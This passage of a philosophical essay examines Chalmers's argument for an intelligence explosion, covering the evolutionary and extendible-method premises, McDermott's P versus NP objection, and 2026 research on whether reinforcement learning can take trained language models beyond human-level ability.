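A more literal version of the argument would run evolution again on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimate the computing power this would take by counting neurons. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, and if each has 10⁵ neurons, as a fruit fly does, that makes 10²⁴ neurons. They multiply by ten to cover other animals. Simulating 10²⁵ neurons over a billion years of evolution in a one-year run would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how detailed the neuron model is. (The inputs they list give about 10³⁴, not 10³¹, at the low end.) The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10¹⁶ operations per second. At the rate hardware was improving, a factor of ten every 6.7 years, another century would add about fifteen orders of magnitude and reach roughly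 10³¹.

Engineers could use much less computation than a rerun of evolution would need, because natural selection searches for intelligence inefficiently. It also selects for immune systems and fast maturation, keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and gets stuck on designs that a person would see how to improve. Shulman and Bostrom thought engineers might reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and had no way to tell which. But their total leaves out the animals' bodies and surroundings, which nature provided and a simulation would have to supply. They doubted that literally rerunning evolution on a computer could succeed.

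Later estimates measure the total number of operations instead of the number per second. On that scale, Shulman and Bostrom's range is about 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra put the figure at 10⁴¹ in her 2020 "biological anchors" report, which used it as one of several guesses at the computation needed for transformative AI. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt checked her figure by converting the energy that Earth has received from the Sun into computation. This gave at most 6 × 10⁴⁰ operations at the efficiency of a human brain, or 2 × 10⁴⁰ at that of a whole human body. Their result gives some support to Cotra's estimate of the size of evolution's search, but it does not settle how much computation an artificial version would need. Ahuja and Schmidt had first hoped to estimate the computation needed to simulate the environment,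 but made little headway.

### Second place, and the evidence from trained systems

Plotnitsky objected in the symposium that evolution might be too complex to reproduce. Chalmers agreed that hundreds of millions of years of evolution involve far more complexity than a brain, but replied that artificial evolution need only produce intelligence, not repeat that history. He would be surprised if this required more complexity than people could manage within centuries, though he had no conclusive argument. Because of this worry and the selection effect, he ranked the evolutionary argument below the emulation argument.

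The concession weakens his case only slightly, because either argument, if sound, is enough to establish the premise. A flaw in one is not evidence that the premise is false. Suppose someone gives the emulation argument a 0.8 chance of being sound and the evolutionary argument 0.5. If the two were independent, the chance that at least one is sound would be 1 − (0.2 × 0.5), or 0.9. The combined chance is somewhat lower because they are not fully independent: both fail if the mind depends on something nonphysical that no one can build.

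By 2026 there was also evidence that needed no inference from biology. In December, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published data on how the models of his company, Anthropic, had improved. The pseudonymous commentator backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, highlighted its disclosure that most of these frontier models took no more than 10²⁶ operations to train, though the most capable may have taken more. Cotra's figure for evolution is 10¹⁵ times as large. Her figure includes all of evolution's failures, while the engineers' covers a single successful run, but they would need a million billion runs of that size to make up the difference.

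The error in Cotra's forecast also supports the idea that foresight speeds up the search. Her report pointed to the 2050s for AI that matches people, which now looks too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces most of the error to her estimate of how quickly researchers would find more efficient algorithms. She expected efficiency to grow by about 30% a year, but it roughly tripled each year. Over five years, 30% annual growth multiplies efficiency by less than 4, while tripling every year multiplies it by 243. By November 2026, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) was using the work AI systems were doing inside a laboratory to judge how close superintelligence might be, which is much more direct evidence than the number of neurons in insects.

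People would have existed in 2026 whether or not training neural networks worked, so no selection effect guaranteed that it would, and its success is evidence that algorithms for intelligent behaviour are not extremely rare. Chalmers reasons from evolution to machines, but this evidence runs the other way, because the success of machines gives some reason to think that evolution was not extraordinarily lucky. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the leading systems learned largely from text written by people, whose intelligence evolution had already produced. The equivalence premise, however, requires only that machines match people, and it allows them to learn from people.

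## The second premise: extending a method past human level

The equivalence premise requires only a machine as intelligent as an average person. The extension premise adds that, within decades of the first such machine, there will be one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. Chalmers first argues for this from a general pattern in which people who make a computational product soon make a better one, and the old one becomes obsolete. He expects the same to happen with AI.

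This is weaker evidence than it looks, because many computers and programs became obsolete when faster or cheaper ones replaced them, and Chalmers stipulates that speed alone does not count as intelligence. He therefore needs a reason to expect intelligence itself to improve, and he looks for it in the method people will have used to build the AI.

### The argument from extendible methods

An extendible method, in Chalmers's sense, is one that people can easily improve so that it yields more intelligent systems. The argument runs:

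1. If there is AI, people will have produced it by an extendible method.
2. If people produce AI by an extendible method, they will soon have the capacity to extend the method.
3. Extending the method that produces an AI will yield an AI+.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, if there is AI, there will soon after be AI+.

Chalmers says that lines 2 and 3 follow immediately from the definition of "extendible", so only line 1 needs support. An extendible method is easy to improve, so the people who have it can soon improve it, and the improved method yields something more intelligent.

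He is right about this if the definition covers a large enough improvement. AI need only match an average person, so improving it a little would produce a system slightly above average, well short of AI+. For line 3 to be true by definition, an extendible method has to be one that people can easily improve until its products surpass the most intelligent human. Chalmers's wording doesn't specify how far the improvement must go. On the stronger reading, lines 2 and 3 hold, but line 1 is then almost as strong as the extension premise itself. The argument is still useful because it replaces a vague question about what follows AI with a more definite one about how people will build AI and how much further the same technique could go.

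Chalmers also relaxes line 1 to allow the first AI to come from a method that is not extendible, provided that this method soon leads people to one that is. He finds it plausible that an extendible method exists, since if AI is possible at all, it should be possible to produce it through learning or evolution. But even if such a method exists, people might not find it for a century, so the relaxed version works only if having the first AI makes the search much quicker.

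### Methods that extend and methods that do not

People can already reliably produce human-level intelligence by having children, whether or not they understand how reproduction works. But Chalmers remarks that if we have better sex, it does not follow that our babies will be geniuses. Genetic engineering may one day change this, but for now people do not know how to produce greater intelligence through reproduction.

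Teaching may be similar. After a talk at Berkeley, a teacher in the audience pointed out to Chalmers that Good's reasoning could apply to education, because a "superteacher" could train even better teachers, leading to a teaching explosion. Chalmers thought the argument might fail at the first step, because the training that produces ordinary teachers might never produce a superteacher, even with simple improvements.

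The limit is easier to see with brain emulation. An emulation is meant to reproduce what a particular brain does, so beyond a certain point, improving it only makes the copy more faithful. Engineers could reach the top of the human range by copying the most intelligent person alive, but even a perfect copy would only equal that person, and AI+ has to be more intelligent.

Chalmers's main argument for the equivalence premise relies on brain emulation, the route to AI he defends most confidently. This is awkward for him because, as he acknowledges, emulation does not by itself lead to AI+. He suggests that emulations could still help if they ran on faster hardware or in large clusters, if researchers modified them, or if studying them taught researchers how the brain thinks.

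Suppose engineers emulate a thousand capable researchers and run each at a hundred times normal speed. In a year, the emulations would do 100,000 researcher-years of work. They could spend that time looking for a method that produces AI+, although none of them would be AI+, since none would be more intelligent than the person it came from. They would accomplish less than that if they had to wait for physical experiments or compete with one another for computing power.

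Modifying an emulation is a more direct route. Researchers could add simulated neurons, or change how connections adapt, and keep whatever made the emulation more intelligent. If a change did harm, they could go back to a saved copy, which is impossible with a living brain. Whether they should treat an emulated person this way is a separate question. People might copy a brain by brute force without understanding it, and then they would not know what to change. But they could experiment on an emulation much more easily than neuroscientists can on brains now, and they would have decades to do so before the extension premise failed.

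Chalmers expects direct programming to be extendible, because people have been able to improve almost every program in several respects. The programmers of such an AI would also know what each part was for. A chess program beat the world champion in 1997, and programmers went on to improve chess programs well beyond that, so human level was not a barrier in chess. But chess is a narrow task with a clear winner, and it is harder to tell whether a change has made a system more intelligent in general. Chalmers also expects artificial evolution and machine learning to be extendible, because people could improve the algorithm and let the process run further.

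Enhancing living brains could produce greater-than-human intelligence without anyone building a separate AI first. Chalmers mentions genes, drugs, surgery, education and implants, as well as better and better tools outside the brain, which he and the philosopher Andy Clark argued in 1998 can become part of an "extended mind". He counts a system as artificial if its thinking relies on nonbiological parts, so a sufficiently intelligent person with an implant would be AI+. An equally intelligent person enhanced only by genetic engineering would not be, but might be just as good at building AI+.

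Including tools makes the standard less clear. A good mathematician with a computer can already do things that no unaided mathematician can. If the human standard is the unaided brain, AI+ in this sense may have existed for decades. But "current human standards" should probably include the tools people use now, in which case an extended mind has to outperform the best people who already have computers.

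Chalmers expects enhancement to be at best the first stage of an explosion, because a biological core limits speed and its architecture may limit thought. Without new technology, improvement would be slower still. Hanson had pointed to other sources of growth in intelligence, and in reply Chalmers considered the Flynn effect, a rise in IQ scores of about three points per decade. At that rate, three hundred years would add 90 points, which he thought might at best bring people to the level of AI+. This would take centuries, rather than the decades specified in the extension premise.

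### The claim that people are at a limit

AI+ only has to be slightly more intelligent than the most intelligent person, so an opponent of the extension premise must explain why progress would stop between average human intelligence and that level. It could hardly stop much below the top of the human range, because gifted people are proof that such intelligence is possible.

The boldest explanation is that people are as intelligent as anything could be. This assumes that physics and the principles of computation set a limit at just the level evolution has recently reached. Chalmers thinks it would be "extremely surprising" if evolution had come close to exhausting what is possible. He cites the AI researcher Drew McDermott, otherwise one of his firmest critics, who said it would be surprising if the minimum intelligence needed for civilization were also the maximum possible. Our ancestors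 started building cities quite soon, in evolutionary terms, after they became able to, so we are probably nearer the minimum. The limit would also have to apply to combinations of abilities. No one has been the best mathematician, novelist and engineer of their time, and most people would consider a machine that was all three more intelligent than any human.

The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued in the symposium for a different limit. He classed systems by what they can compute, and held that an ordinary computer can never create a machine in a higher class, which could solve problems no ordinary computer can. Chalmers replied that intelligence is not the same as computational class. If people belong to the same class as ordinary computers, so do mice, apes and Einstein, and Bringsjord gave no reason to think that any human is near the top of that class.

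It is more plausible that people are at a local peak. More intelligent systems would then be possible but hard to reach from systems like us, because every small change would reduce intelligence. Chalmers thinks this unlikely because minds can vary in very many ways. If each of a hundred independent changes had an even chance of helping, the chance that none helped would be about one in 10³⁰.

The odds for a real brain are less favourable than that, since evolution has had a long time to test small changes and has kept many that helped. But evolution selects for survival and reproduction. A bigger brain needs more food and makes birth more dangerous, so evolution may have rejected changes that would have made us more intelligent, and a machine need not have those drawbacks. Designers can also notice a promising design some distance from the current one and go to it directly, which Chalmers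 calls "hill-leaping". The local-peak objection assumes both that no small change works and that no one can find a better design further away. It also applies more to emulations than to other machines, because an AI built on different principles from the brain starts somewhere else and may be easy to improve even if the brain is not.

An opponent could instead accept that there are more intelligent systems and easy paths to them, but say that our power to create intelligence stops at our own level. This seems a strange coincidence. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander offered something like an explanation in the symposium when he argued that designing a system of greater than human intelligence requires complete self-knowledge and a complete cognitive psychology. Chalmers answered that people might emulate a brain first and understand it later, and that machine learning and artificial evolution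 might take a route quite unlike human intelligence. His second answer is better here, because emulation without understanding gets only to human level. Emulation also provides the best explanation of the coincidence. If copying brains were the only way people ever found to make AI, they could create only human-level intelligence, because that is the level of what they would be copying. The opponent would have to add that centuries of other research had failed and that the emulations could do no better.

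### McDermott's theorem

McDermott (2012), in *Response to ‘The Singularity’ by David Chalmers*, held that no method is extendible without limits. The journal printed a faulty draft because of a misunderstanding with the editors, and McDermott put a corrected version on his website at Yale. The full title of his separate report, *Theorem (informal statement)* (McDermott, 2012), gives its result, that there are no extendible methods in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP.

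P and NP are classes of yes-or-no questions, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in *P ?= NP* (2017). A question is in P if a computer can answer it quickly, meaning in a number of steps no greater than the question's length raised to some fixed power. It is in NP if, whenever the answer is "yes", there is a proof of this that a computer can check quickly. For example, a computer can easily check whether a proposed airline timetable makes the desired profit, but there are astronomically many timetables to try. Everything in P is also in NP. If P = NP, then whenever a computer can check an answer quickly, it can also find one quickly. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, and Aaronson says in *My responses to GASARCH’s P vs. NP poll* that he is almost certain of it, but no one has proved it.

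For a problem of size 100, a method that takes *n*² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, which would take a computer doing a billion steps a second some 40 trillion years. In the same time, a computer a thousand times faster could only handle a problem of size 110. If thinking consisted of finding exact solutions to problems that need 2ⁿ steps, a much better machine would hardly get further than we do.

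McDermott's theorem concerns NP-complete problems, the hardest in NP. A fast solution to any one of them would give a fast solution to everything in NP. In his formal version of an extendible method, each round of improvement produces a new program that must solve, in polynomial time (the kind of limit that defines P), every solvable problem up to a certain size in an NP-complete class. That size grows with the number of rounds.

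Such a method would make P equal to NP. Suppose that the program after *n* rounds can solve problems up to size *n*², that each round is quick, and that one polynomial limits the running time of all the programs. Someone with a problem of size 10,000 could run a hundred rounds and give the problem to the resulting program. The same procedure would work for a problem of any size, and the total time would still be polynomial, so it would be a fast general solution to an NP-complete problem. If P ≠ NP, no such method exists, and line 1 of Chalmers's argument is false on McDermott's definition of "extendible".

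### Why the extension premise survives the theorem

Chalmers replied that he needs extendible methods only to get from AI to AI+, and for this "small finite extendibility is enough". The theorem then poses no threat, because it concerns problems that grow without limit. A method could improve steadily for a thousand rounds and then break down, even if P does not equal NP.

In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected to what McDermott required of each program. An intelligence explosion needs a program that improves itself until it vastly outperforms people, and people cannot quickly solve every problem in an NP-complete class either. Muehlhauser and Salamon agreed with McDermott that P probably does not equal NP, but denied that this counts against an explosion. Muehlhauser sent McDermott the rebuttal and reported that McDermott agreed with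 it.

Aaronson makes the same point about people and machines in general. If P ≠ NP, the limit plausibly applies to brains as much as to computers. To outdo us, machines would need only "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that evolution gave us. Differences in intelligence among people show that this is possible in principle, since Einstein could be a better physicist than his colleagues without P equaling NP.

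Hardness in the worst case is also a poor guide to what computers can do in practice. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on the website of the pseudonymous writer Gwern, collects examples. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route through a set of cities, and no known algorithm does this quickly in every case. Yet researchers have solved cases with up to 85,900 cities exactly, and by 2007 they had a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. Chess and Go are also computationally hard, but machines play both better than any human. The essay also criticizes the technologist Ramez Naam, who argued from complexity that there will be no runaway growth in intelligence. Naam's example begins with an AI twice as intelligent as the entire team that built it, so he grants AI+ and disputes only what comes after.

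Good approximations are not always available. Aaronson points out that cryptography depends on problems for which people cannot find good enough solutions, and that for many NP problems even a reasonable approximation is out of reach unless P = NP. He adds that our experience is biased because we do not attempt searches we know are hopeless. If designing a better mind were like breaking a code, McDermott's conclusion might be right, even though his theorem does not establish it. But the two seem different, because an almost correct key is usually worthless, while a design slightly better than the last is what engineers are looking for. Aaronson lists setting a neural network's millions of weights among the searches with too many possibilities to try one by one, yet engineers get useful networks without finding the best weights.

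Some of McDermott's criticism still stands. He is right that methods run out, and Chalmers does not expect any single method to lead all the way from AI to AI++. McDermott's worry that each gain may be smaller than the last is an objection to the third premise. His best point against the second is that Chalmers never shows that any actual method can be extended far enough. Even a "small" extension has to go from the level of an average person to beyond that of the most able, and Chalmers supports it mainly by generalizing from other software. Chalmers reports that McDermott allows for hundreds of AI+ systems, so McDermott disputes the argument for the extension premise, not the premise itself. A proper answer to him would have to establish how far the method engineers actually use, which in 2026 is training neural networks, can go past its human examples.

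## Whether systems that are trained and not understood can be taken past human level

Engineers who train a neural network choose a design and a learning procedure, and the procedure then sets billions of numbers, called weights, which nobody can fully interpret. They cannot look for the part that limits the system, as a programmer can in a chess program she wrote, because they don't know what each part is for. If AI arrives this way, its makers may not know why it works, and so may not know how to improve it. They could then have a machine as intelligent as an average person without knowing how to build one more intelligent than any person. If that lasted for decades, the extension premise would be false.

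Chalmers covers trained systems in one sentence, in which he expects people to improve the learning algorithm and extend the learning process soon after it yields AI. Yampolskiy (2017) reports in *The Singularity May Be Near* that the computer scientist Toby Walsh objected to this sentence in 2016, on the grounds that it confuses the intelligence to do a task with the capability to improve one's intelligence at the task. Yampolskiy thought this was probably the strongest of Walsh's six objections to an intelligence explosion. But it has less force against the step from AI to AI+, because people do the improving at that step, and they have already shown that they can design learning algorithms by producing the AI. Walsh would need a reason to think that their ability reaches its limit at that point.

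### Aleksander's demand for self-knowledge

Aleksander's claim that designing a system more intelligent than humans requires complete self-knowledge would be such a reason, since people plainly lack it. Awret reports that Aleksander also thought people would not, in the foreseeable future, design machines that are as good at designing machines as people are. Chalmers replied that the gap between the AI of 2012 and human-level AI was a reason to doubt forecasts of human-level AI within years or perhaps decades, but hardly a reason to doubt his own forecast of within centuries.

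Chalmers answers the objection about self-knowledge by saying that machine learning and artificial evolution may take a route unlike human intelligence. This explains how people could reach human level without a theory of their own minds, but it does less to explain how they could go further with a system they do not understand. Explaining that requires questioning Aleksander's assumption that designers must understand what they are making before they make it. Farmers bred faster horses and heavier cattle for centuries before anyone knew what a gene was. They needed animals that differed from one another, a way to tell which were faster or heavier, and time.

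McDermott's doubts are harder to answer with this example. According to Awret, McDermott argued against extending any of the three methods Chalmers relies on (direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution), and held that breakthroughs in hardware design are discontinuous and unpredictable. Breeding works because small differences between parents often produce small differences in their offspring. If progress in AI needed rare, large changes with no useful intermediate steps, trying small changes and keeping the good ones would not work.

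### What "opaque" can mean

People who call a trained system opaque may mean that nobody can read its mechanism, that nobody can edit it by hand, or that nobody can predict what a change will do. Experiments show that a system can be opaque in one of these senses but not in another.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a small set of internal features that a language model uses for arithmetic. Switching these features off substantially lowered the model's accuracy in mathematics. But adding them directly to an earlier version of the model, from before a round of training that had improved it, recovered only a small fraction of the improvement. The researchers understood part of the mechanism but could not reproduce the full gain by editing the model, although training had produced it without anyone needing to understand how.

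It is sometimes possible to predict how well a trained system will perform without understanding how it works. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) built chess-playing language models with between 5 million and 1 billion weights. The models first learned to predict moves in human games and later practised on chess puzzles. The better a model predicted human moves, the better it solved puzzles after practice, with a rank correlation between 0.93 and 0.99. The researchers could therefore estimate how further training on human games would affect puzzle-solving without knowing how the models chose their moves. Such regularities hold for averages and over a limited range, and some have broken down.

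Of the three, unpredictability is the most damaging to Chalmers's premise, because it means engineers must try many changes to find one that helps. Suppose one change in fifty raises a system's score by 1% and the rest do nothing. Doubling the score then takes 70 successes, or about 3,500 trials. Engineers can manage that if each trial takes an hour on a small model, but not if it takes months on a large one. They therefore experiment on small models and rely on the results carrying over. Even then, they can make progress without knowing why a change helped, as long as they have something to adjust, a test that can distinguish better from worse, and some changes that pass it.

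### What engineers can adjust

One option is to adjust the learning algorithm. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, attributes most of the last decade's growth in algorithmic efficiency to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. This is some evidence, at least for software, against McDermott's view that progress comes in unpredictable leaps.

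They can also use more computing power in training. This is consistent with Chalmers's stipulation that speed is not intelligence, because a larger or longer training run doesn't just make the same system faster; it produces a different system that can do things a system from a smaller run could not.

The choice and timing of training data also matter. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that models with 8 billion weights did not begin to combine two facts without writing out the intermediate step until they had been trained on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It recommends mixing examples of reasoning into the data from early in training.

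A model can also do better without further training if it has longer to reason before it answers. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) selected problems on which further training had helped most when models were limited to about 4,000 tokens per answer. Without that training, the models got 44% of these problems right under the same limit and 80% with about 64,000 tokens. Whether the extra time makes a system more intelligent depends on how one separates speed from intelligence. If intelligence is measured by what a system could do given unlimited time, the models already had the ability before the limit was raised.

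Finally, engineers can train a model by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Much of the dispute about a human ceiling concerns what this method can add.

### Why imitation might stop at the best people

Training can take a system past human level in a board game. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo, which had first learned from human games of Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero (2017), knew only the rules, started with random moves and learned by playing against itself. Within three days it was strong enough to win 100 games out of 100 against the version that had played Lee. Its engineers could not have told it which moves to play, but the rules of Go determined who had won each game, and its training needed no other test.

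Language models cannot yet start from nothing in this way. Shen and colleagues explain that a model has so many possible outputs that, if its weights were random, almost none of its attempts would earn a reward. Engineers therefore first train it to predict text that people wrote. A model that learned this perfectly would write as people do, and would probably reason roughly as well as they do.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, give a proof of this for an idealized case. Suppose *k* experts answer the same questions, and a model learns to reproduce the mixture of their answers exactly. Its average score is then the average of their scores,

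(*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*ₖ)/*k*,

and an average can't be higher than its largest member. A perfect imitator therefore never beats the best expert.

The same paper identifies a way round the result. A model produces a probability for each possible answer. By lowering a setting called the temperature, engineers can make it choose the most probable answer nearly every time instead of choosing in proportion to the probabilities, which in effect takes a vote among the experts. Suppose that in a chess position each player finds the one good move 40% of the time and plays each of twelve bad moves 5% of the time. A model that imitates the players faithfully also plays the good move 40% of the time, but one that always picks the most common move plays it every time.

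To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained models with 50 million weights on games from the website Lichess, excluding players above a set rating for each model. The models were given only the written moves, not the board or any ratings. At a temperature close to zero, the models limited to players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500, clearly better than anyone they had learned from. The model limited to players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which the researchers attributed to a lack of diversity in its data.

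Voting removes errors that differ from person to person, but not errors people share. If 60% of the players in the example had chosen the same bad move, the model would have played it every time. Voting cannot supply an idea that nobody in the data has had, but it can combine the knowledge of specialists. Zhang and colleagues also prove that if each expert is good in one area and guesses elsewhere, a low-temperature model can beat all of them overall. Imitation could get a little past the most intelligent human in a similar way, since no person is expert in everything, but in any single field the model might still do no better than the people it learned from.

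Engineers may also run out of human text to train on. Genewein and colleagues think engineers may overcome this relatively smoothly by training models on what models generate as they act in simulations or in the world. But models that train repeatedly on the output of earlier models can lose variety and deteriorate, a process known as model collapse. AlphaGo Zero also learned from its own output and got much better. The important difference is that each game had a winner, so the training data contained information that had not come from the model.

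### Whether practice adds ability or sharpens it

A language model that practises on problems with checked answers has that advantage as well. But it can learn only from successes that it sometimes produces, and Yue, Chen and colleagues at Tsinghua University argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) that it therefore learns nothing fundamentally new. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They gave each model *k* attempts at a problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was correct, a measure called pass@*k*, rather than relying on average scores.

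The models did better after reinforcement learning when they had one attempt at each problem, but the originals overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues read the original model's reasoning on 25 elementary problems that it rarely got right and found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of them, so lucky guesses did not explain the result.

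Training can raise a model's average success rate on a single attempt while reducing the share of problems it solves in many attempts. Suppose, hypothetically, that the original model solves each of two problems on 2% of attempts. Its chance of solving a given problem at least once in 128 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹²⁸, or about 92%. If training then raises the success rate on one problem to 60% and lowers the other to zero, the average for a single attempt rises from 2% to 30%, but the expected share of problems solved within 128 attempts falls from about 92% to 50%. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions already within its range, and can narrow that range.

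Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why the hardest problems contribute so little. In a common form of the training, the model makes a group of attempts, and each attempt receives a reward *r* of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The training strengthens or weakens an attempt according to its "advantage",

(*r* − group average)/(group standard deviation + a small constant).

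If every attempt in a group fails, each reward equals the group's average and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the rewards. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, only about 1.6% of groups of sixteen attempts will include a success.

Several later experiments support Yue and colleagues. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* reports on 29 arithmetic problems that a small model got right only after training. With 64 attempts at each, the original model solved all 29. The paper also reports that short training mostly improved how the model formatted its answers, though longer training added a modest gain in reasoning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar test, which cost about three dollars, on a model with 14 billion weights. Training raised the model's single-attempt score by 2.1 percentage points, but with 64 attempts per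 problem, the original model solved more problems than the trained one.

Yang's study is the most thorough of these. He compared 20 released models with the models they were trained from, which already wrote out long chains of reasoning, and split each gain into three parts. "Finishing" is answering before the token limit, and "reliability" is being right more often once finished. "Reach" counts the problems a trained model solved that the original finished but got wrong in all eight attempts, minus those for which the reverse was true. Under tight token limits, finishing accounted for 82% of the change. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on each of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang then checked 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, by rerunning the models or reading their answers. Only 3.5% of these successes, about five, held up.

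The opposing evidence comes mainly from experiments where researchers could inspect every step. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model to rewrite strings of letters by fixed rules, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded it only for reaching the right final letter. They made the harder problems too long to solve one rule at a time within the 256-token limit. On the two hardest levels, the original model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts, but after reinforcement learning it solved such problems within 16 attempts.

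The model did so by inventing valid shortcuts. If one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", the model learned to go from "bae" to "a" in one step, which its earlier training had never shown it. The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, which had to simplify logical circuits. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each of four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts per circuit. Before reinforcement learning, it rarely solved any, even with 1,024 attempts. The trained model also correctly applied, on seven circuits out of nine, a shortcut that its training had never demonstrated or required.

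This result is compatible with Yang's. The hard problems were hard because the ordinary solution did not fit within the limit, so the original model might have solved some of them with more room. By Yang's definitions, much of the gain would probably count as finishing. But a mathematician who finds a lemma that shortens a proof has learned something new, even if the long proof was always possible. Abdulsalam and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning reliably produced the shortcuts only if earlier training had taught the model to apply simplifying rules one after another.

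The evidence from chess is mixed. Shen and colleagues found that on easy puzzles, practice mostly raised the probability of correct moves the model already ranked highly. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three, but it also made wrong moves more probable. The models still struggled to find lines longer than five moves.

Cai and colleagues deliberately tried to widen the range of problems a model can solve. In each of three rounds, they picked about twenty problems at or just beyond the edge of what a model could solve in 256 attempts, showed the model a teacher's worked solutions and then applied reinforcement learning. The share of problems their five models could solve in 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The method helps a weak model catch up with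 its teacher, but it gives less support to the extension premise, because a system already as good as the best people would have no better teacher.

### Why sharpening might be enough

Even if Yue and colleagues are right that reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to do what it could already do, a trained model could still go past its human examples, because long solutions consist of many steps. If a proof has 50 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it will complete the proof about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, which in practice is never. If training raises the rate to 95% per step, the model will complete the proof about 8% of the time, even though it could already do each step before training.

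Yang's evidence fits this. He examined a sample of human-confirmed new steps from the trained models' solutions, and nine out of ten also appeared somewhere in the original models' attempts. Similarly, a mathematician can prove a new theorem without any single inference that would surprise a colleague.

The dispute also matters less to Chalmers's premise because he measures intelligence by behaviour. A system that usually solves a problem has a different disposition from one that solves it once in a thousand attempts, so greater reliability can count as greater intelligence. His premise still requires the gains to continue past the most able people. The experiments above cannot show whether they do, because their models have at most 32 billion weights and mostly work on problems that people have already solved.

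### The mathematics of 2026

The leading models have since done much harder work. Genewein and colleagues cite a finding that AI systems have reached the top of the scale on many benchmarks in recent years. People wrote these tests and usually know the answers, so a high score does not show that a model can do what no person can. It can show expert ability in more fields than one person normally masters, a kind of superiority that combining specialists might explain.

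An unsolved problem is a better test of the imitation ceiling, because there is no solution to imitate. Genewein and colleagues list several such problems on which AI systems succeeded in 2026. One concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians have long wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth can break down, with some quantity such as its speed becoming infinite in finite time. An AI system proved that this can happen in the forced version of the problem, where an outside force acts on the fluid.

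Their list also includes a computer-formalized proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum speed-ups, and a single batch of hundreds of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs that a computer can check. Outside mathematics, it includes the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux.

These results do not settle the dispute about reinforcement learning. To settle it, someone would have to test whether the models, as they were before reinforcement learning, could find the same proofs in thousands or millions of attempts. But the results make it very hard to maintain that trained systems must stop at the level of the best human mathematicians. People had worked on the Navier–Stokes equations for generations, with access to all the literature the models could have learned from, and had not found this proof. Nobody had to understand how a model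 thinks to get this far or to check its proofs.

### Work that is harder to check

All these successes are in work where someone can check whether the result is right. A proof checker can verify a proof, and a tester can confirm a security flaw by exploiting it. AI+ has to be more intelligent than the most intelligent human overall, and much of what intelligent people do, such as running a company or writing a good history, can't be checked in this way. A sceptic can therefore accept the successes in mathematics and still expect trained systems to stay at human level elsewhere.

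Some evidence suggests that practice in one field helps in another. Nearly all the models Yang studied had practised on mathematics, with little or no physics. Their reliability on physics problems still rose in all sixteen cases where the token limit was not the main obstacle, by an average of 3.2 percentage points. The gain is small, and physics is a neighbouring field whose problems also have right answers, so this is little evidence that such practice would help in management or history.

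Where there is no checker, people can judge the results. This works as long as they can tell which of two answers is better, which is often easier than producing a good answer. A panel of historians could probably recognize a book somewhat better than any of them could write. AI+ only has to be slightly better than the best person, so their judgement may be enough to reach it. It would be much less reliable for comparing two systems far beyond the judges. Even at a lower level, a system trained on the judges' verdicts will learn to satisfy any biases they have, such as a weakness for confident prose.

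Real-world outcomes can also be used to check a system's work. Forecasts come true or fail, and companies make or lose money. These tests are slow and noisy, and a system may need many of them to learn anything, so progress in such work should lag behind progress in mathematics. A lag of some years would be compatible with the extension premise, which allows decades. To refute the premise, the sceptic needs whole areas of important work in which neither human judgement nor experience can distinguish the best human performance from a slightly better one. But in such an area it would also be unclear what it meant for one person to be better than another.

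### Improving itself or being retrained

So far people have made the improvements, and it is a further question whether an opaque system could take over from them. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) makes a demand for self-knowledge similar to Aleksander's. It starts from the mathematician John von Neumann's idea that machines below a critical level of complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can build equal or more complex ones. To reproduce, a machine above that level needs a description of itself and the machinery to carry the description out. The paper argues by analogy that a system can keep improving itself without help only if it can form and use an adequate description of itself, and it finds no evidence that current language models can.

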